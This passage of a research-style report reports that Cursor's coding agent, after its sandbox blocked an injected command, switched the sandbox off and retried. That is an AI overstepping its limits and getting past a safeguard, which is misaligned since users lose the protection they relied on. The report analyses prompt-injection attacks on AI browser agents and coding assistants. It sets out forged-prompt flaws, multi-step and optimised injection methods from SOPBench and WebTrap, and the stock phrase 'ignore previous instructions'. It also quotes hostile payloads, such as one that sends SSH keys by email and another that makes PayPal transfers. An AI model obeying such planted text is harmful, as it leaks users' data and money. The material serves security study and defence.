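The new design replaces the background script with a small server on the user's computer. The server uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The task panel now sends the user's prompts to this server as web requests, which any web page can also send. Lee and colleagues confirmed that an attacker's page could forge such a request and inject a prompt without exploiting a memory bug.

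An attacker who previously needed a renderer exploit could now use a few lines of ordinary script. Chrome's Local Network Access permission is meant to block requests from such a script, but it protects a Chromium-based browser only if the browser's developers have adopted a recent enough version of Chromium and left the permission on.

AI Central reports that a November 2025 disclosure revealed an MCP interface in Comet that gave access to the underlying system without the user's explicit permission. Perplexity disabled the interface after the disclosure without announcing the change.

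### Checking who sent a message

To fix the forged-prompt flaw, the background script only has to check, before accepting a new task, that the message came from the extension's own origin and from the task panel's page. Chromium's browser process keeps its own table of which renderer belongs to which origin, and labels each message with the sender's origin before delivering it. A hijacked renderer can write anything in a message but can't change that label. Lee and colleagues give sample code for this two-line check.

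For stored data, they recommend a Chrome setting that stops content scripts from reading an extension's local storage. A content script that needs something harmless, such as the user's colour theme, can ask the background script, which returns only items on a short list. Vibe has no such setting because it isn't an extension, so its developers would have to build the restriction into the browser.

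Developers can also give the renderer access to less. Sider let its content scripts read the user's API key only to test whether a model was available. The background script could run that test instead, so the key would never enter a process that displays untrusted web pages.

These repairs do not restrict the agent's features, unlike most ways of limiting indirect prompt injection. But they do not prevent indirect prompt injection, because a hostile page's text still reaches the model through the proper channel after the background script has verified the user's request. To address this, Lee and colleagues built a separate guardrail that uses a second model to check each action.

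The fixes also depend on the attacker not having taken over the process where the background script runs, so an attacker with a full exploit chain could still get past them.

### Browsers inside coding assistants

Many AI coding assistants now contain a small browser, which lets the agent preview a web app or read documentation. On October 29, 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers and named the pattern EMBRACE. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes the findings in detail. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so the report is partly advertising, but its technical claims are well documented.

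An ordinary browser stops web pages from running commands on the computer and stops local files from reading the user's other files. It also controls the address bar, so a page can't display another site's address as its own. The makers of coding assistants had loosened these restrictions to make their agents more useful, and in each product one of the restrictions failed.

| Product | What failed | What an attacker could do | Status on October 29, 2026 |
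|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | No limit on which files a local page could read | Read files across the disk | No fix |
| Microsoft's VS Code | The limit did not cover background scripts | Read files across the disk | No fix |
| Anthropic's Claude Desktop | The limit did not cover background scripts | Read files across the disk | Apparently fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could choose the address on display | Show a fake sign-in page under a real address | Fixed on October 13 |
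| Cursor | The agent ran a command hidden in a page | Run programs with the user's privileges | Fixed on October 1 |

The first four flaws are failures of web isolation. In the file-reading attack, a developer downloads a project that looks like an ordinary financial report and asks the assistant to set it up. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. A script in the page then starts reading the disk without any visible sign.

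VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted such a page to the project's folder, but the restriction didn't cover web workers, which are scripts that a page can start in the background. The worker found files worth stealing by reading the hidden index files that macOS leaves in folders the user has opened. On Forever's own machine, it collected and sent out the keys and tokens that developers use to sign in to servers and publish software.

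The agent only set up a project as its user had asked and displayed a link. The script could reach the rest of the disk because of the missing or incomplete check, regardless of how the model interpreted the project.

Cursor's flaw was closer to the hijackings that rely on the model. A web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent read the command and asked the user for permission to run it, which the user could give by pressing Enter once. Cursor's sandbox then blocked the command, so the agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

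Forever used the command to open the Calculator app, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run anything. The attack doesn't work every time because it depends on the model's response. When it works, it has the same result as a complete exploit chain but needs no memory corruption, and the agent removes the last barrier. Cursor's maker patched the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it.

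Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports on the file-reading flaws. They pointed to Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project before the assistant works on it. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise.

The companies have a point, since a developer who trusts a project will often run its code, which could read the disk anyway. But VS Code and Claude Desktop were meant to keep pages inside the project's folder, and that limit failed. Anthropic also declined Forever's report but accepted one from another firm, Noma Security, that arrived a day later. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's report of July 27.

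Since the ChatGPT desktop app includes Codex, it would be worth testing whether the app's own browser has the same hole.

### Shorter exploit chains

Lee and colleagues' attack counts against the claim that prompt injection replaces memory-corruption exploits. A renderer exploit is more useful against someone with a vulnerable agent, because the attacker can reach that person's other accounts without the second exploit normally needed.

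Judging by the changes to Google's bounties in 2026, that second half is also harder to get. If an agent accepts forged messages, the attacker can skip that step and needs only the one that is getting easier. The attacker can then do only what the agent can do, such as read pages with Sider or use the victim's email with Nanobrowser.

Attackers may need to exploit software flaws to go beyond an agent's permissions. Researchers at NebuSec showed this with Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which runs on a separate cloud virtual machine for each user. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* explains that Muse used Chromium to turn web pages into PDFs. When the researchers got the assistant to export a malicious page, they could run code in its environment. They then bypassed the service that monitors outgoing traffic, and could steal or alter the user's conversations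 and stored memories.

Even then, NebuSec could not get Muse's login credentials, because Meta had deliberately kept them away from the agent. To get them, NebuSec used an automated system to develop exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the machine's operating system, and took full control of the user's virtual machine. The researchers did not reach other users' machines, and Meta fixed all the flaws before NebuSec published them.

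## What controlled experiments measure

Researchers repeat an attack under fixed conditions and report the attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Two sets of experiments from 2026, SOPBench and WebTrap, give detailed figures for agents that browse. Both found high rates, but they measured quite different things.

### Carrying private data to another site

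SOPBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether an agent that has seen private data on one site will write it into a page on another. In each run, the user first opens a page with private information, such as an airline account, and asks the agent for help with it. The user then goes to a page on a different site, such as a Reddit thread, and asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as reply to a comment. An attacker has planted instructions in the thread for the agent to include the airline details in its reply.

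The tests combine ten categories of private page with five categories of second page, making 50 pairs. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, so the tests used no real person's data and sent nothing to a live site. The attacker's control over the second page varies. On Google Forms, the attacker can own the form and write all of it, but on GitHub, the attacker is an ordinary user who can post an issue or a comment.

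An attack counts as successful only if the data the agent writes into the second page exactly matches the data the attacker requested. An agent that leaks a card number with one digit wrong counts as safe, so the success rates probably understate how often agents leak some private information.

In another respect, SOPBench makes the attack easier. The user has just asked for help with the private data, so it is already in the agent's interaction history when the agent reads the injection. The benchmark therefore tests whether an injection can make the agent leak data it already has. It doesn't test whether an injection could make the agent fetch the data first, as the Reddit comment did when it sent Comet to Gmail.

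Wang and colleagues tested two older research agents (VisualWebArena and SeeAct), BrowserOS, Comet and Atlas. They ran each of the first three 100 times per pair with each of three models. These are the results for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 and injections written by hand:

| Private data from | Leaked to Google Forms | Leaked to X | Leaked to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 100% | 66% | 42% |
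| Bank | 100% | 70% | 27% |
| Airline | 100% | 55% | 11% |
| Email | 100% | 27% | 28% |
| Calendar | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Messages | 100% | 68% | 35% |
| Recruitment and HR records | 81% | 33% | 3% |
| Documents | 100% | 67% | 20% |
| Health insurance | 100% | 46% | 7% |
| Pharmacy | 100% | 36% | 5% |

The average rate is 98% for Google Forms and 20% for Reddit, although the browser and the model are the same in every column. A likely reason is that forms exist to collect information. An agent asked to fill in a form has little reason to question a request for an address or a booking number, whereas a passport number is plainly out of place in a public comment. The attacker's full control of a form may also contribute to the difference.

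The software around the model also made a large difference. With GPT-5.4 and X as the second site, the average rate was 95% for SeeAct, 61% for VisualWebArena and 54% for BrowserOS. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have stronger safeguards, and mention that BrowserOS's system prompt includes a warning about prompt injection.

A newer model helped in only some combinations of agent and site. When BrowserOS used GPT-5.4 instead of o3, a model from 2025, the average rate for Reddit fell from 56% to 20%. But the same change in SeeAct raised the average for X from 85% to 95%.

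### Hand-written and optimised injections

Wang and colleagues also had software improve the injections. One language model writes several versions of the injected text, and the benchmark tries each on the browser from start to finish. A second model scores the results and explains why each version succeeded or failed. The first model then uses the best versions and those explanations to write the next batch. This automates the rehearsal that Zenity's researchers did by hand. The attacker needs a copy of the browser to test on, but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

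Optimising the text often raised the rate considerably. In SeeAct with o3, airline data reached Reddit in 42% of runs with the hand-written text and 84% with the optimised text. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the average for X rose from 54% to 69%. A test that uses only fixed text can therefore make a product look safer than it would be against an attacker who optimises the text.

Wang and colleagues write that optimisation gives higher rates than hand-written text, which is true of most of their results but not all. With o3 in VisualWebArena, optimisation lowered the average rate for Discord from 95% to 86%.

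### Comet and Atlas

The figures for Comet and Atlas are much less precise because a person had to run each test. Wang and colleagues used hand-written injections and tried each pair only three times per model. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight, so three successes don't establish a rate near 100%.

In total, Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the requested data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 92 of 150 (61%). In both browsers, Google Forms again had the highest rate of the five sites. The Washington audit had found no injection that worked on Comet. These results show that some do, but they cover only the transfer of data that the agent had already read.

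### Leaks without an attacker

In one part of SOPBench, BrowserOS leaked data in every run, although nobody was attacking it. The researchers put the private page inside an iframe on the second page, then gave the agent tasks such as summarising the whole page and writing the summary in a text box. The agent read the iframe with the rest of the page and copied its contents into the surrounding page. This happened with all three models and all nine pairs tested.

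This 100% rate applies only to that arrangement. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and the second page contained no injected text. This result also works as a control, since it means the injections caused the leaks in the main experiment.

The iframe test confirms that nothing in BrowserOS stops data from crossing between origins once the agent has read both. It is weak evidence of how often people leak data by accident, because real sites seldom allow this kind of framing, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner conceded. The instruction to summarise everything also comes close to asking for the leak.

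### Hijacking an agent halfway through a task

The attacker in SOPBench needs the agent to write only one piece of text. Creating an access key or finding a file takes several steps, and Lee and colleagues' planted instructions never got an agent to complete them all. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had more success by spreading the instructions along the agent's route.

Researchers built simple sites in which an agent starts at one page and clicks through 6, 8 or 10 levels to find the answer to a question. One page along the way links to a restricted area, such as a simplified copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The user's task never requires the agent to go there. The attacker wants the agent to enter the restricted area, do something harmful and then return to the user's task, so that the user notices nothing.

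WebTrap plants up to three pieces of text, which another language model writes to suit each page:

1. The first sends the agent towards the next trap and gives nothing away about the attacker's goal.
2. The second presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's task.
3. The third, next to the entrance to the restricted area, tells the agent to go in, carry out the goal and come back.

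The second step is close to what Zenity calls intent collision. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact question and can't see inside the restricted area, but knows the layout of the rest of the site.

The researchers also built a file version, in which the agent looks for information in a tree of folders. There the attacker wants it to find a sensitive file and send the contents out with an email tool. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open-weight model, on 24 GitLab tasks and 20 file tasks. (A further 18 tasks used a copy of Reddit.)

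| Setting | Agent began the attacker's goal | Agent completed it | Completed it in at least one of three tries | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 6 levels | 75% | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| GitLab, 8 levels | 88% | 58% | 83% | 42% |
| GitLab, 10 levels | 96% | 67% | 92% | 75% |
| Files | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |

Every column except the fourth shows results for a single try. Without an attack, the agent completed at least 92% of the user's tasks in every setting.

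WebTrap was stealthy in only some of these settings. In the longest web tasks, on GitLab and Reddit combined, the agent achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of runs. But under attack, the agent failed more than half of the user's tasks on the 8-level GitLab site and in the file tests. A user might well investigate when an agent returns no answer.

Liu and colleagues argue that agents become easier to hijack as tasks get longer. The success rates on GitLab do rise with length, from 50% to 58% to 67%, but each increase is two tasks out of 24. WebTrap's advantage over simpler attacks is also sometimes small. On the longest GitLab tasks, a fixed template planted once succeeded 58% of the time, although its attacker knew what the user had asked for. WebTrap's lead was clearer on short tasks and on files, where no other method completed the theft.

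The three pieces of text seemed to depend on each other. On the longest GitLab tasks, the rate fell from 67% to 33% without the first piece, to 38% without the second, and to 13% without the third.

Defences tended to make the agent less useful. A filter that removed suspicious passages stopped every file theft, but the agent then completed none of its user's file tasks.

### What repeated attempts add

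The results for three tries are a rough check on whether an attacker can make up for unreliable injections by repeating them. Repeated tries helped about as much as they would if each try were independent. With a 67% success rate per try on the longest GitLab tasks, three independent tries should produce at least one success 96% of the time, and Liu and colleagues observed 92%. For files, the expected figure is 58% and the observed figure is 55%.

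If repeated attempts were independent, the attack's cumulative success rate on the shortest GitLab tasks would be 88%, but the observed rate was 67%. The attack apparently failed every time on some of those tasks. Repeating the same text may therefore help an attacker less than independence would imply, although rewriting it between attempts could change that.

### Attacks that don't rely on injected instructions

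In SOPBench and WebTrap, the attacker succeeds when the agent treats text on a page as an instruction. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) argues that earlier research concentrated on this kind of attack and overlooked older ones, such as web scams aimed at people. It proposes a threat model that includes these older attacks and finds that they can be more dangerous when the target is an agent. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) also studies social engineering against agents, and traces the problem to agents' reliance on unverified page content.

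An agent looking for its user's bank might land on a convincing copy of the site. Signing in is already part of the task, so the agent could type the password there even if it ignored every injected instruction. Neither SOPBench nor WebTrap would detect this weakness, so a low attack success rate on them doesn't mean that an agent is safe on a hostile site.

Plan injection, an idea from 2025, targets the agent's record of its own work. Some agents store their plan or history outside the model and read it back at each step. An attacker who can alter that record can add a step that the agent later treats as its own decision. This requires more access than posting a comment does. WebTrap produces a weaker version of the effect with page text alone, because an agent that has followed the first trap has those steps in its history.

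### Why the rates can't be ranked

In 2025, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, complained that existing tests used unrealistic scenarios, gave the attacker too much power or looked only at single steps. Later benchmarks have dealt with some of these problems, but in different ways:

| Test | Pages | What the attacker controls | What the agent must do | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
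| SOPBench | Mostly synthetic, with some saved copies of real pages | A post or comment, or a whole form | Write exact private data into the page | Hand-written or optimised |
| WebTrap, web version | Synthetic | Text at up to three points on the agent's route | Complete a harmful task in the restricted area | Generated for each page |
| WebTrap, file version | A simulated folder tree | Text at up to three points in the folders | Find a file, read it and email it | Generated for each folder |
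| Lee and colleagues' injection test | WebArena's test sites | Text in the page | Visit a given address | Generated with a standard program |

BrowserOS had an attack success rate of 89% in Lee and colleagues' test, but in SOPBench with GPT-5.4 its average ranged from 20% to 98%, depending on the second site. BrowserOS therefore has no single attack success rate, and someone who compared its 20% with another browser's 60% from a different benchmark could easily conclude that the wrong product was safer.

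A single experiment can produce several success rates, depending on how success is counted. On the longest GitLab tasks, WebTrap's success rate is 96% if the agent only has to start on the attacker's goal, 67% if the agent has to finish, and 92% if the attacker gets three tries.

Assumptions about the attacker matter just as much. *DoomArena* (2025) assumes an attacker who can only buy advertising space and who hides instructions in banners or pop-ups where an agent will read them but a person won't see them. Anyone with an advertising budget could do this. WebTrap's attacker has to place text at chosen points along the agent's path, which is plausible on a site the attacker owns but much harder on someone else's.

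Liu and colleagues also simplified the steps inside the restricted area, so that the agent wouldn't appear safe just because it lacked the skill to carry out the attack. This is sensible for testing whether the model will obey injected instructions, but it makes the rates a poor estimate of how often the attack would work on the real GitLab, with its menus and security prompts.

Results from synthetic pages may not hold on real ones, though the evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Wang and colleagues repeated a small part of SOPBench with saved copies of real pages, which were not consistently safer than the synthetic ones. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked email data to X in 58% of runs on the saved pages and 27% on the synthetic pages. For airline data, the rates were 40% and 55%. Saved copies still can't reproduce a live site that changes, moderates posts or blocks automated visitors.

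The WebTrap experiments used models from 2025, including DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while SOPBench used several from 2026. SOPBench's mixed results for o3 and GPT-5.4 make it hard to guess how the WebTrap rates would change with a current model, so finding out would require running the same attack again.

A fair comparison would change only the product and keep the tasks, the attacker's powers and the definition of success the same. SOPBench comes close to this for the open-source agents. The attack would also have to adapt to each product, because a fixed set of injections becomes easier to defend against over time. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) automates that kind of testing for web agents.

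### What is still unmeasured for agents with file access

The best figures for file theft come from WebTrap's 20 tasks, but they are imprecise. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true rate at which an attack succeeds at least once in three tries is between 34% and 74%. Their agent had an email tool and worked in a simulated folder tree that already contained the attacker's text. On a real computer, the attacker would first have to get the text into the folders, perhaps inside a project that the user downloads.

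Zenity's calendar attack on Comet instead went from a web page to the user's disk. Neither WebTrap nor SOPBench measures how often an agent would do this, because WebTrap tests web pages and files separately and SOPBench includes no local files. Evidence on how likely a hijacked browser agent is to open a document on the user's computer still comes mainly from demonstrations.

Some other experiments do involve data on the computer. *Mind the Web* (2025) reports a success rate above 80% for automatically generated attacks whose outcomes include stealing files, turning on the camera, phishing and impersonating the user. The attacker only has to post content on a public website. But the rate covers very different kinds of harm and dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often a current agent would hand over a file.

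*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes WebMASLab, a testbed in which agents can use the user's Chrome profile, including saved usernames and passwords. The attacker has no access to the computer and can reach the agents only through web content. This setup is closer to that of someone who installs a browser agent on their own machine. Researchers can also use the testbed to compare a single agent with a group of agents that share the work.

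SOPBench and WebTrap also don't test whether an injected instruction can get an agent to run a command, or to write a file that another program will later execute. Both permissions matter a good deal for the comparison with exploit chains. Cursor's agent ran a command when Forever Security attacked it, but Forever said only that the attack doesn't work every time. A useful experiment would repeat such attacks on current desktop apps with their normal approval prompts switched on, and record how often the agent asked for permission and how often real users gave it.

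## What has been observed in real use

Experiments can show how often an agent obeys planted text, but not whether criminals are planting any. Reports of prompt injection "in the wild" ought to help with that, but they often lump together four quite different events:

- someone puts text on a web page to steer an AI
- a security product detects such text and blocks it
- a criminal hijacks a person's agent and takes something
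- a researcher hijacks a test account to show that the attack works

In 2026, Google, Unit 42 and a group of mostly academic researchers all published searches for planted instructions. Between them they found thousands, including a few that probably came from criminals, but they reported no confirmed case in which a criminal hijacked someone's agent. Only a hijacking of that kind would show that attackers have adopted the method. An agent that exceeds its instructions without an outside attacker is a separate problem.

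### Instructions on public web pages

The most detailed count covers about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches in groups of similar ones and discarded more than half.

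That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They then sorted all 15,387 by purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
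| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Of the 13 meant to steal data, nine targeted the AI's system prompt and four targeted other secrets.

Hardly any of this injected text looks like an attack on someone's browser agent. In the Common Crawl data, website operators wrote about 80% of the injections on their own sites, and the usual targets were crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. Another 220 injections (1.8%) were in comments and other user posts, where an attacker without a website would have to put them.

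About half of the full collection was in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. An agent that reads the DOM or a screenshot would never see text in the headers. Much of the text is also too old to have been written for current products. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection in that copy, a year before OpenAI launched Atlas.

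Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. It then used Gemini to check whether each passage belonged to the page around it, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI away from the site. One was meant to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

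A small number of the injections tried to steal data. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), a blog post by Shamelessly Plugged, quotes one that asked the AI to email the computer's list of user accounts and everything in the user's SSH folder, which normally holds keys for logging in to servers. An agent with access to files and email could do this. However, Google attributed the example of attempted theft in its own post to a website author running an experiment. It saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale.

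Google also reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the underlying counts or say whether it had adjusted for the size of each snapshot, so it's hard to know how much the increase matters.

### Scams and sabotage

The best evidence of criminal intent comes from security data that Unit 42 gathers by monitoring the web. In December 2025, it reported a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Some of the text was invisible, some was assembled by code after the page loaded, and some repeated the command in other languages.

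The attacker clearly put work into this and stood to make money from it. But the target was an advertising company's automated ad reviewer, not an agent acting for a user. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad reviewer.

Unit 42's study describes 12 cases, several of which would harm the user of a browser agent that obeyed them. One page had instructions in a hidden comment to send $5,000 through PayPal, another had instructions to buy running shoes, and a third had instructions to sign the user up for a paid subscription. Less threatening cases included a blog post with instructions for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and a personal site with a request that AI recruiters rate its owner "extremely qualified".

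Unit 42 rates an injection's severity by the attacker's intent because it has limited information about which injections work. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", although a browser agent reading the page usually has no database to delete. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the injections, and attempts to make unauthorised transactions made up 6.2%. Unit 42 doesn't give a total, so 6.2% could be a handful of pages or several hundred. It also gives two figures for attempts to get past content moderation, 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

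*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the security company Forcepoint, reports ten more injections found on live sites. Their aims included financial fraud and API key theft. Like Google and Khodayari's group, Forcepoint searched for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

Searching for English stock phrases finds crude injections well but is bad at finding careful ones. It could easily miss Zenity's calendar attack on Comet, which was partly in Hebrew. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed disguised and non-English text. They also report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the AI's task outright, but the figure is this high partly because they searched for phrases that do this.

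### Whether any AI obeyed

To see whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or about 1.6%.

Models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML, which can reveal that a passage is invisible to human readers. Small models given plain text followed them most often, in 8% of runs. The closed-source models did so in five of 800 runs. In six runs across the experiment, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

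The rates for HTML are low partly because about a fifth of those runs failed when the page was too long for the model. More importantly, the models could only write text. Obeying an injected instruction usually meant writing something silly instead of a summary, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would have sent the $5,000.

These rates are far below those in SOPBench and WebTrap, which used injections written for a particular task and often improved through testing. Most people who plant text on websites evidently don't tailor or test it this way. An attacker who did would presumably succeed at rates closer to those in the benchmarks.

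A blocked attempt would be better evidence of an attack than text on a page, because it shows that a protected system actually encountered the text. It still doesn't show that the agent would have obeyed. None of the three studies reports how often users' agents visited the pages. (The injections that a browser's own detectors have collected come up with the filters.)

### Demonstrations recorded as incidents

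Some incident reports claim more than the research behind them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news about AI harms. Its entry *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* covers Zenity's presentation at Black Hat. The entry describes the WhatsApp attack as a proof of concept, and no criminal was involved, but it classifies the attack as an incident because "the harm is realized, not just potential". The monitor carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

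AgentGuard, a security vendor, made a different mistake with Unit 42's study. Its advisory, *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing*, lists under "observed outcomes" that agents sent users' data to an attacker when asked to summarise an article. Unit 42 reported pages that tried to cause various harms, but it didn't report any agent sending data this way, so the advisory isn't evidence of a confirmed theft.

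Injection attempts on the web are real but rare, appearing on one page in 124,000, and most were written to annoy crawlers. Headlines can give the wrong impression. VPNCentral covered Unit 42's study, published on March 3, 2026, under the title *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly "filling up" with traps for AI agents.

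### Browser flaws that attackers exploited

The record for memory corruption is quite different. When Google learns that attackers have an exploit for a Chrome flaw, it usually says so in the notice announcing the fix. Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, counted eight exploited zero-days by November 10, 2026:

| Flaw | Fixed in | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
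| CVE-2026-2441 | February | Use-after-free in the code for page styles |
| CVE-2026-3909 | March | Out-of-bounds write in a graphics library |
| CVE-2026-3910 | March | "Implementation" flaw in the JavaScript engine |
| CVE-2026-5281 | April | Use-after-free in the code for graphics hardware |
| CVE-2026-11645 | June | Out-of-bounds read and write in the JavaScript engine |
| CVE-2026-85046 | September | Type confusion in the JavaScript engine |
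| CVE-2026-87491 | September | Out-of-bounds write in the JavaScript engine |
| CVE-2026-125350 | November | Use-after-free in the code for XML |

An out-of-bounds write puts data outside the memory set aside for it, and type confusion occurs when a program treats one kind of data as another. So seven of the eight are memory errors. The exception is CVE-2026-3910, which HotHardware's *Chrome Users Need To Update Now As Google Patches Another Active Zero-Day* describes only as an implementation vulnerability.

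Chrome also had eight zero-days in 2025. IBTimes Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) says attackers exploited all of them, but The Hacker News' *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack* (2026) includes in its count flaws that had only been demonstrated. On either count, 2026 had at least matched 2025 with seven weeks left, so attackers did not exploit fewer Chrome flaws as browser agents spread.

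In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 across all kinds of software. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, a historical low and well below their share in 2021 and 2022. The researchers, who work for Google, credit better browser defences but also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding. They don't mention prompt injection as a cause, and the decline in browsers' share began before browser agents were widely available.

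Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 flaws in 2025, up from 31 the year before, and corporate software and equipment accounted for 43, up from 36. So there is evidence that attackers switch targets when browsers get harder to break into, but they seem to have moved to other software flaws rather than to prompt injection.

The 2026 flaws are also relevant to Lee and colleagues' forged prompts, which require control of a renderer but not a sandbox escape. At least three of the eight flaws let an attacker run code, but only inside the sandbox, according to The Hacker News and two Help Net Security articles on the September flaws, *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) and *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). Google has not disclosed how attackers used these flaws, so there is no sign that anyone has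 combined one with a forged prompt.

The September flaws also show that the size of a bounty may be a poor measure of a bug's value to attackers. Researchers reported both flaws in early August and received $1,000 and $2,500. When Google released the fixes about a month later, attackers were already using exploits for both.

### Who uses zero-days

These records are evidence against the claim that attackers have already replaced browser exploits with prompt injection. They are weaker evidence on whether ordinary thieves have started using prompt injection, because they were probably never the main users of browser zero-days.

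In 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments and other customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. They linked only nine of the 90 to groups motivated by money, and many of the flaws those groups used were in corporate software. A spyware customer usually wants lasting access to one person's device, which an injection into a browser agent rarely provides. A thief who will take anyone's login codes might find injection useful, but that thief wasn't using browser exploit chains before. Criminals could therefore adopt injection widely without reducing the zero-day count.

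### Why a hijacking might leave no public record

When attackers exploit a software flaw, investigators can identify the flaw. It gets a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may add it to its catalogue of exploited flaws. IBTimes Australia, citing the security firm Qualys, reported that CISA had listed November's Chrome flaw and given federal agencies until November 24 to install the fix. A hostile comment on Reddit gets no CVE number, so a theft that relied on such a comment wouldn't appear in the catalogue.

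Victims may not notice that their agent was hijacked, especially if it also finishes the task they gave it. A hijacked agent's actions look like the user's to a bank or email provider. Someone who later found an unexplained payment would have good reason to suspect a stolen password.

The web scans didn't cover many of the places where researchers have successfully planted instructions. Common Crawl doesn't contain private email or calendars, and it leaves out most social media. Khodayari and colleagues also note that a hostile site could show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to crawlers. The scans are therefore good evidence that the open web isn't full of competent attacks on agents, but poor evidence about attacks sent in a message to one person.

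There may also be few victims so far because not many people yet let agents work unsupervised in accounts worth stealing from. Google says that injection used to be difficult and that AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated as agents become more capable.

The companies that run the agents are best placed to find out whether prompt injection has hijacked agents in real use. An agent's interaction history can contain both the text it read and the action it took next, and an investigator would need both to tell a hijacking from the use of a stolen password. Google's scan covered archived web pages, not the histories of people who use Gemini in Chrome.

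## Training and filters, and how far they hold

Many of the defences that makers of browser agents use against prompt injection depend on a model's judgement. Either the agent's own model has to ignore the injected text, or a second model has to detect it. Such a defence can catch wording that nobody has seen before, which a fixed rule usually can't. But an attacker can word the text to mislead the model, as Zenity did with the classifiers in Atlas.

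### Marking, training and checking

The easiest defence to add is to mark which text the model should trust. Comet had no such marking when Chaikin and Sahib attacked it. A method called Spotlighting puts markers between trusted and untrusted text and tells the model what they mean. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the page's text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Both methods only change the input, so they can be used with any model. An attacker can leave the markers in place and still succeed by writing something that the model acts on anyway, for example by presenting the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task.

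A developer can also train the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a web page has no authority. The model sees many pages with instructions that conflict with the user's task and learns to stay with the task. An attacker can respond by making text appear to come from a higher-ranked source. For example, the email that hijacked Claude for Chrome contained an invented conversation between Claude and its user.

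Training of this kind needs examples of attacks. A fixed collection is easy to use, but the model may learn to resist only similar attacks. Alternatively, the developer can run an automated attacker during training to search for injections that work on the current version of the model. The developer trains the model on those injections, and the attacker searches again. To defeat a model trained this way, an adversary has to find an approach that the automated attacker missed.

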